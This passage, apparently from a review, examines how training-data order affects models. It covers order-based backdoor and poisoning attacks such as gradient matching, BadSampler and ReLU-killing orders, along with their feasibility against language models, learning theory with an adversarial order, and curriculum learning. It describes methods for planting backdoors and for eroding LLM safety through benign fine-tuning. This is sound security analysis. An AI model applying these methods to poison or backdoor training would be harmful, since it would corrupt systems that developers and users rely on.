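Slowing or wrecking a model gives an attacker only crude control. To make the model learn something specific, attackers normally alter the data. They might paste a pattern onto some training images and label them all "ship", so that the trained model classifies anything with that pattern as a ship. Shumailov and colleagues got a similar result from unaltered, correctly labelled images by controlling only their order.

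The method relies on the fact that examples affect the weights only through their gradients. A batch gradient is an average, and many different batches can have nearly the same one. The attacker works out what gradient a batch of altered images would produce, then looks for genuine images that produce something close to it:

gradient of the genuine batch ≈ gradient of the altered batch

Suppose a model has two weights and an altered image would give the gradient (1, 1). Two genuine images with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), so training on them together moves the weights in the same way. The model can therefore learn to respond to a trigger that none of its training images contain. But the right images may not exist: if the second number in every genuine gradient were twice the first, as in (1, 2) and (3, 6), no selection could average to (1, 1).

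Shumailov and colleagues tested this on VGG16, another image classifier, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. They used two triggers. One was a flag-like pattern across the whole image, and the other was nine white lines at the top. The table shows how often the model assigned images with a trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
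|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Altered images | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Flag, with model access | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Flag, without model access | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| White lines, with model access | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| White lines, without model access | 18% | 17% | 16% |

The headline success rates are 91% (± 13) for the white-box attack, which has access to the model, and 68% (± 19) for the black-box attack, which does not, compared with over 99% for altered images. The first two rates come from different batch sizes, which makes the black-box attack look stronger than it should. With batches of 32, the white-box attack reached 91% and the black-box attack reached 56%. The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes, so success also depended heavily on which class the attacker wanted.

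The choice of trigger mattered even more. Both triggers changed the images by the same amount, yet when the attacker had no access to the model, the white lines worked only slightly more often than chance. Shumailov and colleagues explain that their method mainly controls what the model does when it is already making a mistake, on inputs far from its training data. Such a backdoor would therefore be unreliable for an attacker who needs a particular trigger to work.

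The backdoor was hard to notice, though, because accuracy on normal images stayed within about two percentage points of the unattacked models, whereas the ordering attacks above ruined it. Shumailov and colleagues also used gradient matching to change the classification of a single chosen image. This took three to five batches for two of the networks they tried, ten for a third and about fifty for VGG16, and it reduced the models' accuracy by at most 10%.

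All of these results rely on batch replacement, which uses some genuine examples more often and skips others, so none of them comes from a change of order alone. Shumailov and colleagues obscure this when they write in their summary that a few "reordered batches" can introduce a backdoor. To show that order alone is enough, an attacker would have to use the skipped examples later in training, so that every example is used equally often, and the backdoor would have to survive those updates.

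### Later attacks

*BadSampler* applies the idea to federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. A compromised client could send the server any update, but many servers discard updates that look abnormal. Liu and colleagues reasoned that updates computed from genuine examples, with only their order changed, would be harder to filter out.

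When run for comparison in this federated learning setup, the 2021 ordering attack reduced test accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for a simple classifier of clothing images, 3.7 for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These losses are far smaller than the original ones, but the conditions were also harder for the attacker, who controlled at most 10 of 100 clients. Only a tenth of all clients took part in each round, and honest updates diluted the malicious ones. The result indicates that a small minority of clients cannot do much by ordering their data, not that the original attack failed to replicate.

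Liu and colleagues' own attack lowered accuracy by up to 19.3 points, and by 9 points against one of the strongest server defences they tried. They describe it as simply changing the order of clean data, but their sampler draws repeatedly from a pool of difficult examples. The model trains on these examples more often than they appear in the dataset, which could account for the attack's whole advantage over the 2021 attack. They also meant to keep training accuracy high so that the attack would be hard to notice, but on the small CIFAR-10 network it fell from 64% to between 44% and 49%.

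The most recent attack targets ReLU units, a common network component. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and no gradient then passes through it, so a unit whose input is negative for every example may never recover. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to push units into this state by choosing which training examples came first. At each position, they tested the available examples and kept the one whose update most reduced the sum of the weights in a chosen layer.

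In one experiment, 100 chosen examples came before the rest of MNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits. After five epochs the network reached 95.04% accuracy, compared with 95.93% without the attack. A difference of less than one point could be partly chance, because each condition had only one run and the damage did not grow steadily with the number of chosen examples. Using 20 lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, while using 50 lowered it by 0.26.

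In the same work, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images with a single label, and accuracy usually ended at about 86–88%, even though the program shuffled the enlarged dataset. Adding 0.33% more data reduced accuracy roughly ten times as much as choosing the opening sequence did. An attacker who can do either has little reason to change only the order, unless they expect someone to inspect the data.

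Their ordering attack also requires a lot of computation, even for a small network that recognises digits. They considered only 5,000 of the 60,000 images as candidates to keep the computation manageable, but choosing 100 of them one at a time still means testing about half a million short training sequences.

### Would the attacks work on a large language model?

The only language task in the 2021 experiments was classifying news articles, which is far simpler than training a chatbot. The classifier averaged the numerical representations of an article's words and passed the result through three layers. Reordering batches did not harm it, but Shumailov and colleagues report that attacks similar to their image backdoors also work on text.

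Pretraining a large language model differs from these experiments in ways that mostly hurt the attacker. The black-box attack spends its first epoch recording the data, and pretraining often lasts only about one epoch, so training would end at about the time the attack could begin. An attacker who could read the whole dataset in advance could rank it before training, but the 2021 threat model assumes the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data.

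Running the surrogate would also be hard to hide. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A surrogate with a billion weights, small by current standards, would need about 9 × 10²² operations to process the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining. That would take a modern data-centre chip tens of thousands of hours, far more computing time than malicious code in a disk or file system could use unnoticed.

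Large batches make reordering even weaker. Language-model batches often contain thousands of text sequences. The averages of random batches of 2,048 examples vary only an eighth as much as those of random batches of 32, so it matters less which batch comes first. Large batches do not protect against regrouping, because an attacker could still fill one with similar documents.

The effect of scale is less clear for gradient matching. Shumailov and colleagues expect their attack to become more effective as datasets grow, because a larger dataset offers more gradients to choose from. But a model with billions of weights has a gradient with billions of components, which makes a close match much harder to find. In their experiments, larger batches made the white-box backdoor less reliable, though the black-box results showed no steady trend.

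Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, since it often uses a small dataset, small batches and several epochs, much like the image experiments. Attackers can already do damage at this stage by selecting harmless-looking examples, but that requires control over more than the order. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method, related to gradient matching, that picks benign examples whose gradients are close to those of harmful ones. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) uses 100 benign examples to undermine the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot model from Meta. An attacker who controls only the order could not leave out the rest of the dataset, which might dilute or reverse the effect.

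The case against order-only attacks on language models rests on arguments about scale and a lack of demonstrations, not on failed attempts. The modest differences between random data orders in PolyPythias do not rule out such attacks either, because a random shuffle will practically never produce a sorted sequence. The most plausible attack would simply sort documents into long blocks by source, language or topic. It would need no surrogate and would work in a single pass. The one-weight example also suggests that long blocks still matter at learning rates too low for individual swaps to have much effect. Anyone watching the training loss would probably see it jump at the start of each block, but they might not suspect an attack, since developers often divide training into blocks on purpose.

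## What does learning theory guarantee when an adversary chooses the order?

Learning theory can cover every order of examples, including those that no attack experiment has tried, by assuming that an opponent chooses the order and the learner must still succeed. Under this worst-case assumption, called adversarial presentation, some learning problems become impossible while others remain solvable. In many of these theorems, the opponent also chooses the right answer or the examples themselves, and this extra freedom causes much of the difficulty.

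### Identifying a language from an opponent's list

E. Mark Gold introduced the classic version of the problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A language here is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The adversary secretly picks one language from a collection that the learner knows, then lists its strings in any order. Repeats are allowed, but every string must appear eventually. After each string the learner guesses the language and gets no feedback. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

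Gold proved that no learner can do this for a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a simplified proof. It uses the languages {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the language of all positive whole numbers. The opponent repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then lists 1s and 2s until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current language, the opponent never moves on, and the learner has failed to identify a finite language. Otherwise, the list will contain every positive whole number, but the learner will keep returning to finite languages and never settle on the infinite one.

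If every language in the collection is finite, the learner can succeed by always guessing exactly the set of strings listed so far. Adding an infinite language to the collection creates the difficulty. Johnson emphasises that the proof covers every possible learner, so a built-in preference for simple or small languages does not help.

The opponent in this proof both orders and repeats numbers. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives an example that needs no repetition. The collection contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. The opponent lists integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, but holds back one, say 5, until the learner guesses "all integers except 5". The opponent then presents 5 and starts holding back another number. Every integer eventually appears once, but the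 learner guesses wrongly infinitely many times.

The order of examples alone can decide whether a learner succeeds. For example, one simple learner guesses "all integers" as long as the list follows the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … exactly. After any departure, it guesses every integer except the earliest one in that order still missing from the list. If the target is the set of all integers and the opponent keeps to the order, the learner is right from the start. If the opponent lists the same integers, each exactly once, in any other order, the learner is wrong from the first departure onward.

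Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a collection is identifiable if and only if each of its languages has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller language in the collection contains in full. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess that language without risking a guess that is too large. The set of all integers has no tell-tale here, because any finite set of integers leaves some number out, and the language lacking only that number contains the whole finite set.

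An opponent who chooses the order can't prevent learning if the examples are informative enough. If the list eventually includes every string, correctly labeled as inside or outside the language, the learner can go through the candidate languages in a fixed sequence and guess the first that fits all the labels so far. Whatever the order, some label eventually rules out each wrong candidate ahead of the right one.

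### When the order carries information

The integer problem becomes easy if the opponent must list the language's members in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, and so on, without repeats. The learner described above then succeeds on every language in the collection, because it can tell that 5 is missing when the list jumps from −5 to −6. It could not tell this from the same integers in an arbitrary order.

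Gold proved a much more general result. As Johnson reports, a learner can identify any recursively enumerable language, meaning any language whose strings some program can list, if a primitive recursive program generates the list the learner sees. Roughly, a program is primitive recursive if each of its loops has a limit fixed before the loop starts. The learner can go through all such programs in turn and guess the first whose output matches the list so far. The first mismatch rules out a wrong program, so the learner eventually settles on a program that reproduces the entire list.

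Such a learner succeeds by working out how the opponent generates the list, but only if it may answer with a program that lists the language. If it must instead give a program that decides whether any given string belongs to the language, learning is again impossible. Learning is also impossible if the opponent may use any program that always produces a next string, because no learner can list all of those programs and no others.

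In a small practical parallel, the internal frequencies of LeDoux's arithmetic networks matched a stride that appeared only in the order of the training pairs. Randomly shuffling the pairs prevents this kind of leak but does not make Gold's problem solvable.

### Randomly drawn text

Angluin studied random lists in a 1988 technical report. Each string is drawn independently from a probability distribution that gives every string in the target language a positive probability and all other strings zero. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), Angluin showed that if a collection of languages is not identifiable from an adversary's list, then for every learner there is a language in the collection and a distribution for which the learner has at least a one-third chance of never settling on a correct answer. The 2024 paper strengthens this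 result by showing that, with at least the same probability, the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often.

The opponent no longer controls the order but can still choose the distribution, so it can make some strings extremely rare. A learner that has not seen 5 after a million draws cannot tell whether 5 is missing from the language or just rare. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, studied learners that can calculate a minimum probability for each string in each candidate language. If 5 belongs to the language and has at least a 1% chance of appearing on each draw, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 draws is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so its absence is strong evidence that the language does not contain it.

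In language identification, the same collections of languages are learnable whether examples arrive in a hostile order or are drawn at random. Random draws do allow guarantees about speed, whereas an adversary who chooses the order can delay success for as long as they like. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when identification is possible, the probability of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially with the number of random draws.

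### Generating strings without identifying the language

A learner may not need to know exactly which language it faces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's opponent but asked the learner only to produce new strings that belong to the language. They proved that one algorithm can eventually do this without error for every countable collection of infinite languages, in whatever order the strings arrive. ("Countable" means that the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

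*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the algorithm in outline. At step n, the algorithm discards every candidate language that lacks a string already listed. It arranges some of the rest in a chain in which each language contains all the later ones, then outputs an unlisted string from the last language in the chain that is among the first n candidates. After enough steps, the true language is always in the chain and every language after it is a subset of it, so every string the algorithm outputs from then on is valid.

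In the integer example, with "all integers" as the first candidate, the chain consists of "all integers" and "all integers except the earliest unlisted one in the standard order". The algorithm can output any unlisted integer except the earliest. If the target lacks 5, the opponent will eventually list every integer that precedes 5, and from then on the algorithm avoids 5. If the target lacks nothing, every output is valid, so the algorithm never needs to find out which case it is in. The opponent can prolong the period of mistakes by holding back 0 for a million steps, but cannot make it last forever.

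*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites a proof that letting the opponent repeat strings does not change which collections allow generation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show a stronger guarantee for finite collections, where a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for correct generation, regardless of which examples they are or what order they come in. No fixed number is enough for identification, even with just two candidates, such as "all strings" and "all strings of even length", because the opponent can withhold strings of odd length for as long as they like.

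The algorithm achieves this reliability by drawing its output from a part of the language that may be narrow. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for any collection that is not identifiable, no generator that builds text one token at a time can be sure of eventually covering the whole language without producing invalid strings. Language models build text this way, but the result assumes that a model receives only valid strings and no corrections. Adding labelled invalid strings makes full coverage possible.

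### Mistake bounds

In online learning, we count the mistakes a learner makes as it learns. In each round, an adversary presents an example, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct label. At least one rule from a known class must fit all the labels. A mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes the learner can make against any adversary.

Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s how to calculate the best possible mistake bound. His method uses a tree in which each node is an example and its two branches are the labels "yes" and "no". Each path from top to bottom must fit some rule in the class. An opponent can start at the top and always follow the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction, which forces one mistake per level. The depth of the deepest such tree is called the Littlestone dimension, and it equals the best mistake bound for a learner that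 predicts without randomness.

The dimension can be infinite even for very simple rules. Suppose that points on a continuous line are "yes" to the right of some unknown threshold and "no" to its left. The opponent presents the midpoint of the range where the threshold might lie, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and repeats this in the remaining half. The range can always be halved again, so the mistakes never end. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the same rules are learnable from randomly drawn points, so here, unlike in language identification, success depends on whether the points are drawn at random.

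### An opponent who controls only the order

The opponent on the continuous line chooses the points and labels as well as the order. In 1997, Shai Ben-David, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour separated these sources of difficulty by giving the learner the whole sequence of points in advance, leaving only the labels unknown. This setting is now called transductive online learning. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) mentions a variant in which the learner knows the set of points but not their order. This variant is the closest match to an opponent who controls only the order of a known dataset.

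Suppose a learner must label 1,023 known points on a line, where points to the left of an unknown threshold are "no" and points to the right are "yes". The threshold can lie in any of 1,024 gaps, counting the space beyond each end. If the points arrive from left to right, the learner can predict "no" until it is wrong. That mistake reveals which gap contains the threshold, so the learner then knows all later labels.

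Suppose the opponent always presents the middle point of the remaining range, starting with point 512. Each label halves the number of gaps where the threshold could lie, from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and so on down to 1. The learner therefore makes ten predictions with no evidence for either label. For any fixed method of prediction, there is a threshold for which all ten are wrong. If the learner always predicts the label that would be correct for most of the remaining gaps, no order can force more than ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those gaps.

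The table shows results for a learner that predicts this way. The averages assume that every gap is equally likely to contain the threshold.

| Order of the points | Most mistakes | Average mistakes | Average labels needed to locate the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1 | 1 | 512 |
| Random | At most 10 | 3.6 | About 680 |
| Middle of the remaining range | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The order that causes the most mistakes also teaches the learner the threshold fastest, and after all 1,023 labels the learner knows the threshold in every case. A high mistake count is therefore a poor measure of harm to the final model. The average of five mistakes also shows the limits of controlling only the order, because the opponent cannot change the labels and a learner that happens to guess well may make few mistakes or none.

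Knowing the order in advance would not help the learner if the opponent fixed it without regard to the threshold. The opponent could present point 512, then 256 and 768, then the middles of the four remaining ranges, and so on, and each level would still contain one point with an uncertain label. If the opponent instead chose the order to fit the threshold, announcing a sequence that goes from 512 to 256 would reveal that the threshold lies to the left of 512.

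*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) generalizes this limit. A learner that knows the n points can keep its mistakes to at most about v log n, where v is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have v = 1, because no threshold can label the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no". An opponent free to invent new points could instead force a mistake in every round.

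### How fast gradient descent converges in different orders

These results concern the best possible learner, but gradient descent may do badly on an order that another learner could handle. Theorists have mainly studied how fast it converges on strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single lowest point. *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir, 2020) compares several ways of presenting n examples for k epochs. The table gives the convergence rates for quadratic losses, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, with a learning rate roughly proportional to 1/(nk).

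| Order | Remaining error | With n = 1,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst order, repeated every epoch | 1/k² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Random draws with repeats | 1/(nk) | 10⁻⁵ |
| One random shuffle, repeated every epoch | 1/(nk²) | 10⁻⁷ |
| A new shuffle every epoch | 1/(nk)² + 1/(nk³) | 10⁻⁹ |

The earlier case with one weight explains most of the pattern. Suppose half the training examples pull the weight up and half pull it down. In the worst order, all the upward pulls come first, so the imbalance between upward and downward pulls reaches about n/2. In a random shuffle it reaches only about √n, and under strict alternation it never exceeds 1. The remaining error grows with the square of this imbalance, which explains the factor of n between the worst order and a single random shuffle. Reshuffling every epoch does better than repeating one shuffle because the imbalances from different epochs partly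 cancel.

Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Permutation-Based SGD*, proved that for some losses with a single weight, the best orders converge exponentially faster than random ones. They also found orders that speed up training on quadratic losses with many weights. For strongly convex losses in general, they proved random orders optimal, but only in how quickly the error falls with the number of epochs. Other orders can still do better in how quickly it falls with the number of examples. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) cites proofs that the ordering algorithm GraB outperforms random reshuffling in this way and is itself optimal.

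These rates offer little guidance on pretraining a large language model. In a 2021 follow-up paper, Safran and Shamir showed that shuffling reliably beats random draws with repeats only when the number of epochs exceeds the condition number, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. This ratio is often large, while pretraining may last only about one epoch. The theorems also assume a single best solution, so every order that converges must reach the same model. LeDoux's arithmetic task violates that assumption, which may be why a repeated shuffle succeeded where constant reshuffling failed.

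### Forgetting in linear models

Other theorems cover training in long blocks, where a model trains fully on one task before starting the next. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron and colleagues, 2022) studies this for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Forgetting is defined there as the average error on earlier tasks after training on later ones, and it is called catastrophic if it does not shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

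This can happen even when one setting of the weights solves every task. In an example with two weights, the model is a point on a plane, and each task has a line of perfect solutions. All the lines cross at the shared solution. Training fully on a task moves the point to the nearest place on that task's line.

Suppose 91 lines cross at the shared solution, each turned one degree from the one before, and the point starts on the first line at a distance of 1 from the crossing. If the tasks come in order of angle, each move is tiny and almost at right angles to the direction towards the crossing. After the 90 remaining tasks, the point is still 0.986 from the crossing. The average squared error across the tasks is about 0.49, barely below the 0.50 after the first task. In random order, consecutive tasks usually differ by much larger angles, and the average squared distance falls below 4% of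 its original value after ten more tasks.

Repeating the tasks also helps. In this example, returning to the first task after the last one moves the point straight to the shared solution, because their lines are perpendicular. Evron and colleagues proved more generally that forgetting cannot be catastrophic when a model keeps cycling through T tasks. In the worst case, forgetting falls in proportion to T²/√k or T²d/k, where k is the number of training blocks so far and d is the number of weights. For random orders, they also proved bounds that do not depend on T.

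Those random orders could repeat tasks, so the benefit might have come from repetition. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) removed this confound by proving that forgetting shrinks even if every task appears only once, provided that their order is random and some setting of the weights solves them all. After k tasks, the expected forgetting is at most

min(7/(k − 1)^¼, (d − r + 1)/(k − 1)) × a constant

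The constant depends on the scale of the data and the shared solution, and r is the average number of independent constraints that a task places on the weights. The result concerns order alone, but its guarantee can be weak. The part of the guarantee that does not depend on the number of weights falls to 0.1 only after about 24 million tasks. With 100 weights and one constraint per task, the other part falls to 0.1 after about 1,000 tasks.

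The condition that one solution fits all the tasks is important because no order can satisfy two tasks that conflict, as the two batches did in the one-weight example. Training fully on either task will undo some of the training on the other. Safety training may conflict with later training in this way, and random ordering could then at best produce a compromise.

### Choosing between equally accurate solutions

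A mistake bound limits the number of wrong predictions, a convergence rate limits the remaining loss, and a forgetting theorem limits the error on earlier tasks. These guarantees apply equally to an honest model and a flattering one if the honest answer in the training data is always the one the user wants to hear.

Linear regression avoids this problem in a way that neural networks do not. If the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and correct output 2, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it perfectly, but gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally, so it reaches (1, 1). Larger datasets also have only one perfect fit that gradient descent can reach from zero, if they have any, because every update is a combination of the training inputs and exactly one such combination fits the data perfectly. Every order that eventually fits all the data therefore leads from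 zero to the same weights.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, as the different frequencies in LeDoux's networks show, and a theorem about accuracy does not distinguish between such solutions. A theorem about values would have to predict which of several rules gradient descent learns when all of them fit the data. Gold's framework at least clarifies what order could contribute. If the honest answer is also the welcome one in every example, no reordering will produce an example that separates honesty from flattery. Order could still favour honesty or flattery through its effect on gradient descent, or by carrying a pattern of its own, as the missing 5 does in the list of integers.

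## Does a planned curriculum change what a model learns?

A planned curriculum can change what a model learns, but researchers have measured mostly small changes, in accuracy and linguistic skill rather than preferences. Some reported gains could also come from faster learning, using some examples more often, or an unlucky shuffle in the comparison run.

### Faster learning or a different model

The idea of starting with easy examples goes back to research on language acquisition. Bengio and colleagues turned it into a general training method for neural networks in 2009, and suggested that an easy-to-hard order might help a network reach a solution sooner and might also lead it to a better one. A shuffled model that trains for longer will end up much the same if the order only saves time, but if the order leads to a different solution, some difference should remain however long both models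 train.

Developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling. At that point, a model that learns faster has a lower loss than a slower one, even if both would eventually reach the same solution. A higher score at the end of a fixed budget is therefore weak evidence that the order led to a different solution. It would be more convincing to find that the curriculum model is better at one skill and worse at another.

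Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020). They ranked the training images by difficulty and used a pacing rule to set how many were available at each point in training. Some models started with the easiest images and some with the hardest. A control group used a random ranking, but its training set grew in the same way. In standard training, curricula had at most a marginal benefit, and the random ranking did as well as the others. Any benefit seems to have come from the growing training set rather than the order of difficulty.

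Starting with easy images did help when training was short or when many labels were wrong. The gain in short runs fits the idea that curricula save time. The gain with wrong labels may instead occur because mislabelled images tend to rank as difficult, so they join the training set late and the model trains on them fewer times. That gain would come from how often the model trains on these images rather than from order alone.

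Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur also found that networks learn images in a highly consistent order even without a curriculum. This may be why an explicit curriculum adds so little.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* also suggests that curricula mostly affect timing in language models. Its experiments used models of up to a billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text. All the runs went through the same sequence of phases, and the curricula mainly changed how long a model spent in each one. The direction of the order still mattered, since a curriculum based on the variety of verbs in a text lost much of its accuracy advantage when the researchers reversed it.

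### Balancing gradients instead of ranking difficulty

An order can also speed up training without ranking examples by difficulty. *GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) chooses an order in which every stretch of training pulls the weights in nearly the same direction as the whole dataset would. It measures how far an order is from this goal by subtracting the average gradient from each batch's gradient, adding up the differences in sequence, and taking the largest size the running total reaches. This imbalance accounts for the difference between the convergence rates given above for the worst order and a random shuffle.

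The obvious method picks, at each position, the batch that keeps the running total smallest. This requires storing every gradient and comparing all the remaining batches at each position. For some sets of n gradients, it also does worse than a random shuffle, producing an imbalance proportional to n rather than about √n.

GraB avoids both problems by improving the order a little in every epoch:

1. When training computes a batch's gradient, subtract an estimate of the average gradient.
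2. Give the result a plus or minus sign, whichever keeps the signed running total smaller.
3. In the next epoch, use the plus batches first, in their current order, and then the minus batches in reverse order.

Suppose the model has one weight and six batches whose gradients differ from the average by +3, +1, +2, −2, −1 and −3, in that order. The running total is 3, 4, 6, 4, 3, 0, so the imbalance is 6. The second step gives the signs +, −, −, +, −, − (with ties going to plus). The next epoch's order is therefore +3, −2, −3, −1, +2, +1. Its running total is 3, 1, −2, −3, −1, 0, so the imbalance falls to 3.

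This works because the running total of the plus batches is the average of the old running total and the signed running total. If the signed total stays small, each epoch cuts the imbalance roughly in half, until it is about as small as the signed total. The method assumes that a batch's gradient does not change much between epochs.

For general smooth losses, Lu and colleagues prove a convergence bound whose main term is better than that of random reshuffling by a factor of n^⅓, where n is the number of batches. With 1,000 batches, the factor is 10. In their experiments, the models did better on both training and validation data. However, GraB needs the gradients from one epoch to order the next, so it cannot help a language model that passes over its data only once.

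GraB makes each part of training resemble the whole dataset, which reduces the influence of order on the final model, while a curriculum deliberately makes the parts differ.

### Sorting pretraining data by quality

*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest recent gains from order alone. Developers often score web pages for quality to decide which ones to keep. Dai and colleagues used the same scores to sort the pages that remained. Each model saw every page exactly once, whatever the order.

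A model with 160 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of educational web text, averaged 37.09% on eight benchmarks with shuffled data and 37.61% with the examples sorted from lowest to highest score. The best order, SAW, reached 38.78%. SAW also moves from low-scoring to high-scoring examples, but it goes back and forth through some score ranges and shuffles the examples within small windows.

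These figures alone are weak evidence. A model this small scores close to chance on several of the benchmarks, and Dai and colleagues report the best of several settings for SAW. They averaged the shuffled result over three runs, which gives only a rough idea of how much results vary between shuffles. Their larger runs are better evidence because those runs used the settings that had worked best on the small model. The table shows average benchmark accuracy after training on 50 billion tokens from each of two datasets.

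| Parameters | FineWeb-Edu, shuffled | FineWeb-Edu, SAW | QuRatedPajama, shuffled | QuRatedPajama, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 40.5% | 43.1% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| 470 million | 44.2% | 46.8% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| 1 billion | 46.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 47.7% | 50.1% | 47.3% | 48.4% |

SAW did better in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely by chance. The gains range from 0.6 to 2.7 points and do not grow steadily with model size.

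Part of the gain seems to come from the data used at the end of training. In the small runs, the three orders that ended with the highest-scoring tenth of the data had average accuracies between 37.5% and 38.3%, while the three that ended with the lowest-scoring tenth averaged about 37%. Using the best data first made little difference in pretraining unless good data also came last. Long stretches of similar data also helped. When Dai and colleagues divided the sorted data into two passes, each rising from low to high scores, accuracy was 38.19%. With 100 such passes it was 36.97%, no better than shuffling, presumably because so many short passes amount to mixing the data.

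Simple low-to-high sorting also made the small model worse at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel. Its score fell from 15.97% to 13.85%, and from 14.26% to 9.90% on the second dataset, although average accuracy rose both times. During the second half of training, the sorted model also became worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth of its own training data. Faster learning alone would not explain these declines. The model seems to have shifted towards the educational text at the end of its training and away from other kinds of writing.

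### Learning-rate decay

Saving the best data for last conflicts with another common practice, lowering the learning rate as training goes on. Dai and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which falls smoothly to a tenth of the peak rate. If we ignore the warm-up, the last tenth of the data receives only about 2% of the total learning rate under this schedule, compared with 10% at a constant rate. So even when every example appears once, a curriculum changes the size of the update that each example gets. To rule this out, an experimenter has to keep the learning rate constant.

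*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo et al., 2026) describes the problem, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the practical conclusion. SAW's gains indicate that a decaying rate does not always waste the best data, though the gains might have been larger with a gentler schedule.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test of how a curriculum interacts with the learning rate schedule. The developers raised the share of curated data during the last 10% of training under two schedules, a cosine schedule and one that held the learning rate constant until dropping it rapidly during that last 10%. More curated data improved the benchmark score with the late drop but slightly lowered it with the cosine schedule. The developers suspect that the cosine schedule left the learning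 rate too low for the model to adapt to the new data. The test changed the mixture of data as well as its order, but the same problem could affect a curriculum that only reorders the examples. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that under some schedules the final model best fits data from well before the end of training, so the best place for good data may be earlier than the very end.

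### Curricula in fine-tuning

In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), Jia, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 mathematics problems for three epochs. They ranked the problems in several ways, such as by number of reasoning steps or by the model's uncertainty, and tried each ranking in both directions.

Neither direction was best overall. One of the largest gains came from giving Llama 3.1 8B the problems with the most reasoning steps first. It then solved 70.9% of a set of school word problems, compared with 62.5% after shuffled training. For Mistral 7B, 23 of the 40 scores from orders based on problem difficulty were below the shuffled model's, which contradicts Jia and colleagues' claim that such orders "consistently outperform" shuffling.

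The Mistral results also show why it is risky to rely on one shuffled run. Nearly all of the 20 planned orders beat the shuffled model on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, and none beat it on MATH, a set of competition problems, whether the order was easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy. Sorting of any kind may help with simple problems and hurt with difficult ones, or the shuffled run may have been unusually bad at ASDiv and unusually good at MATH. Jia and colleagues would have needed more shuffles to tell. Each test also had only 512 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points from the choice of questions alone.

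Jia and colleagues also kept whichever checkpoint had the lowest validation loss. The final models for different orders could therefore have stopped training at different points and trained on some examples more often than others. Even though the dataset was fixed, the models may have differed in more than the order of their examples.

Another experiment measured the models' confidence in their answers, which is closer to a behavioural trait than accuracy is. Both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training changed confidence relative to the shuffled model. Jia and colleagues conclude that easy-to-hard training makes a model more cautious, but the measures are inconsistent. Easy-to-hard orders reduced perplexity compared with hard-to-easy orders, which suggests more certainty, but they also reduced the gap between the model's top two choices, which suggests less.

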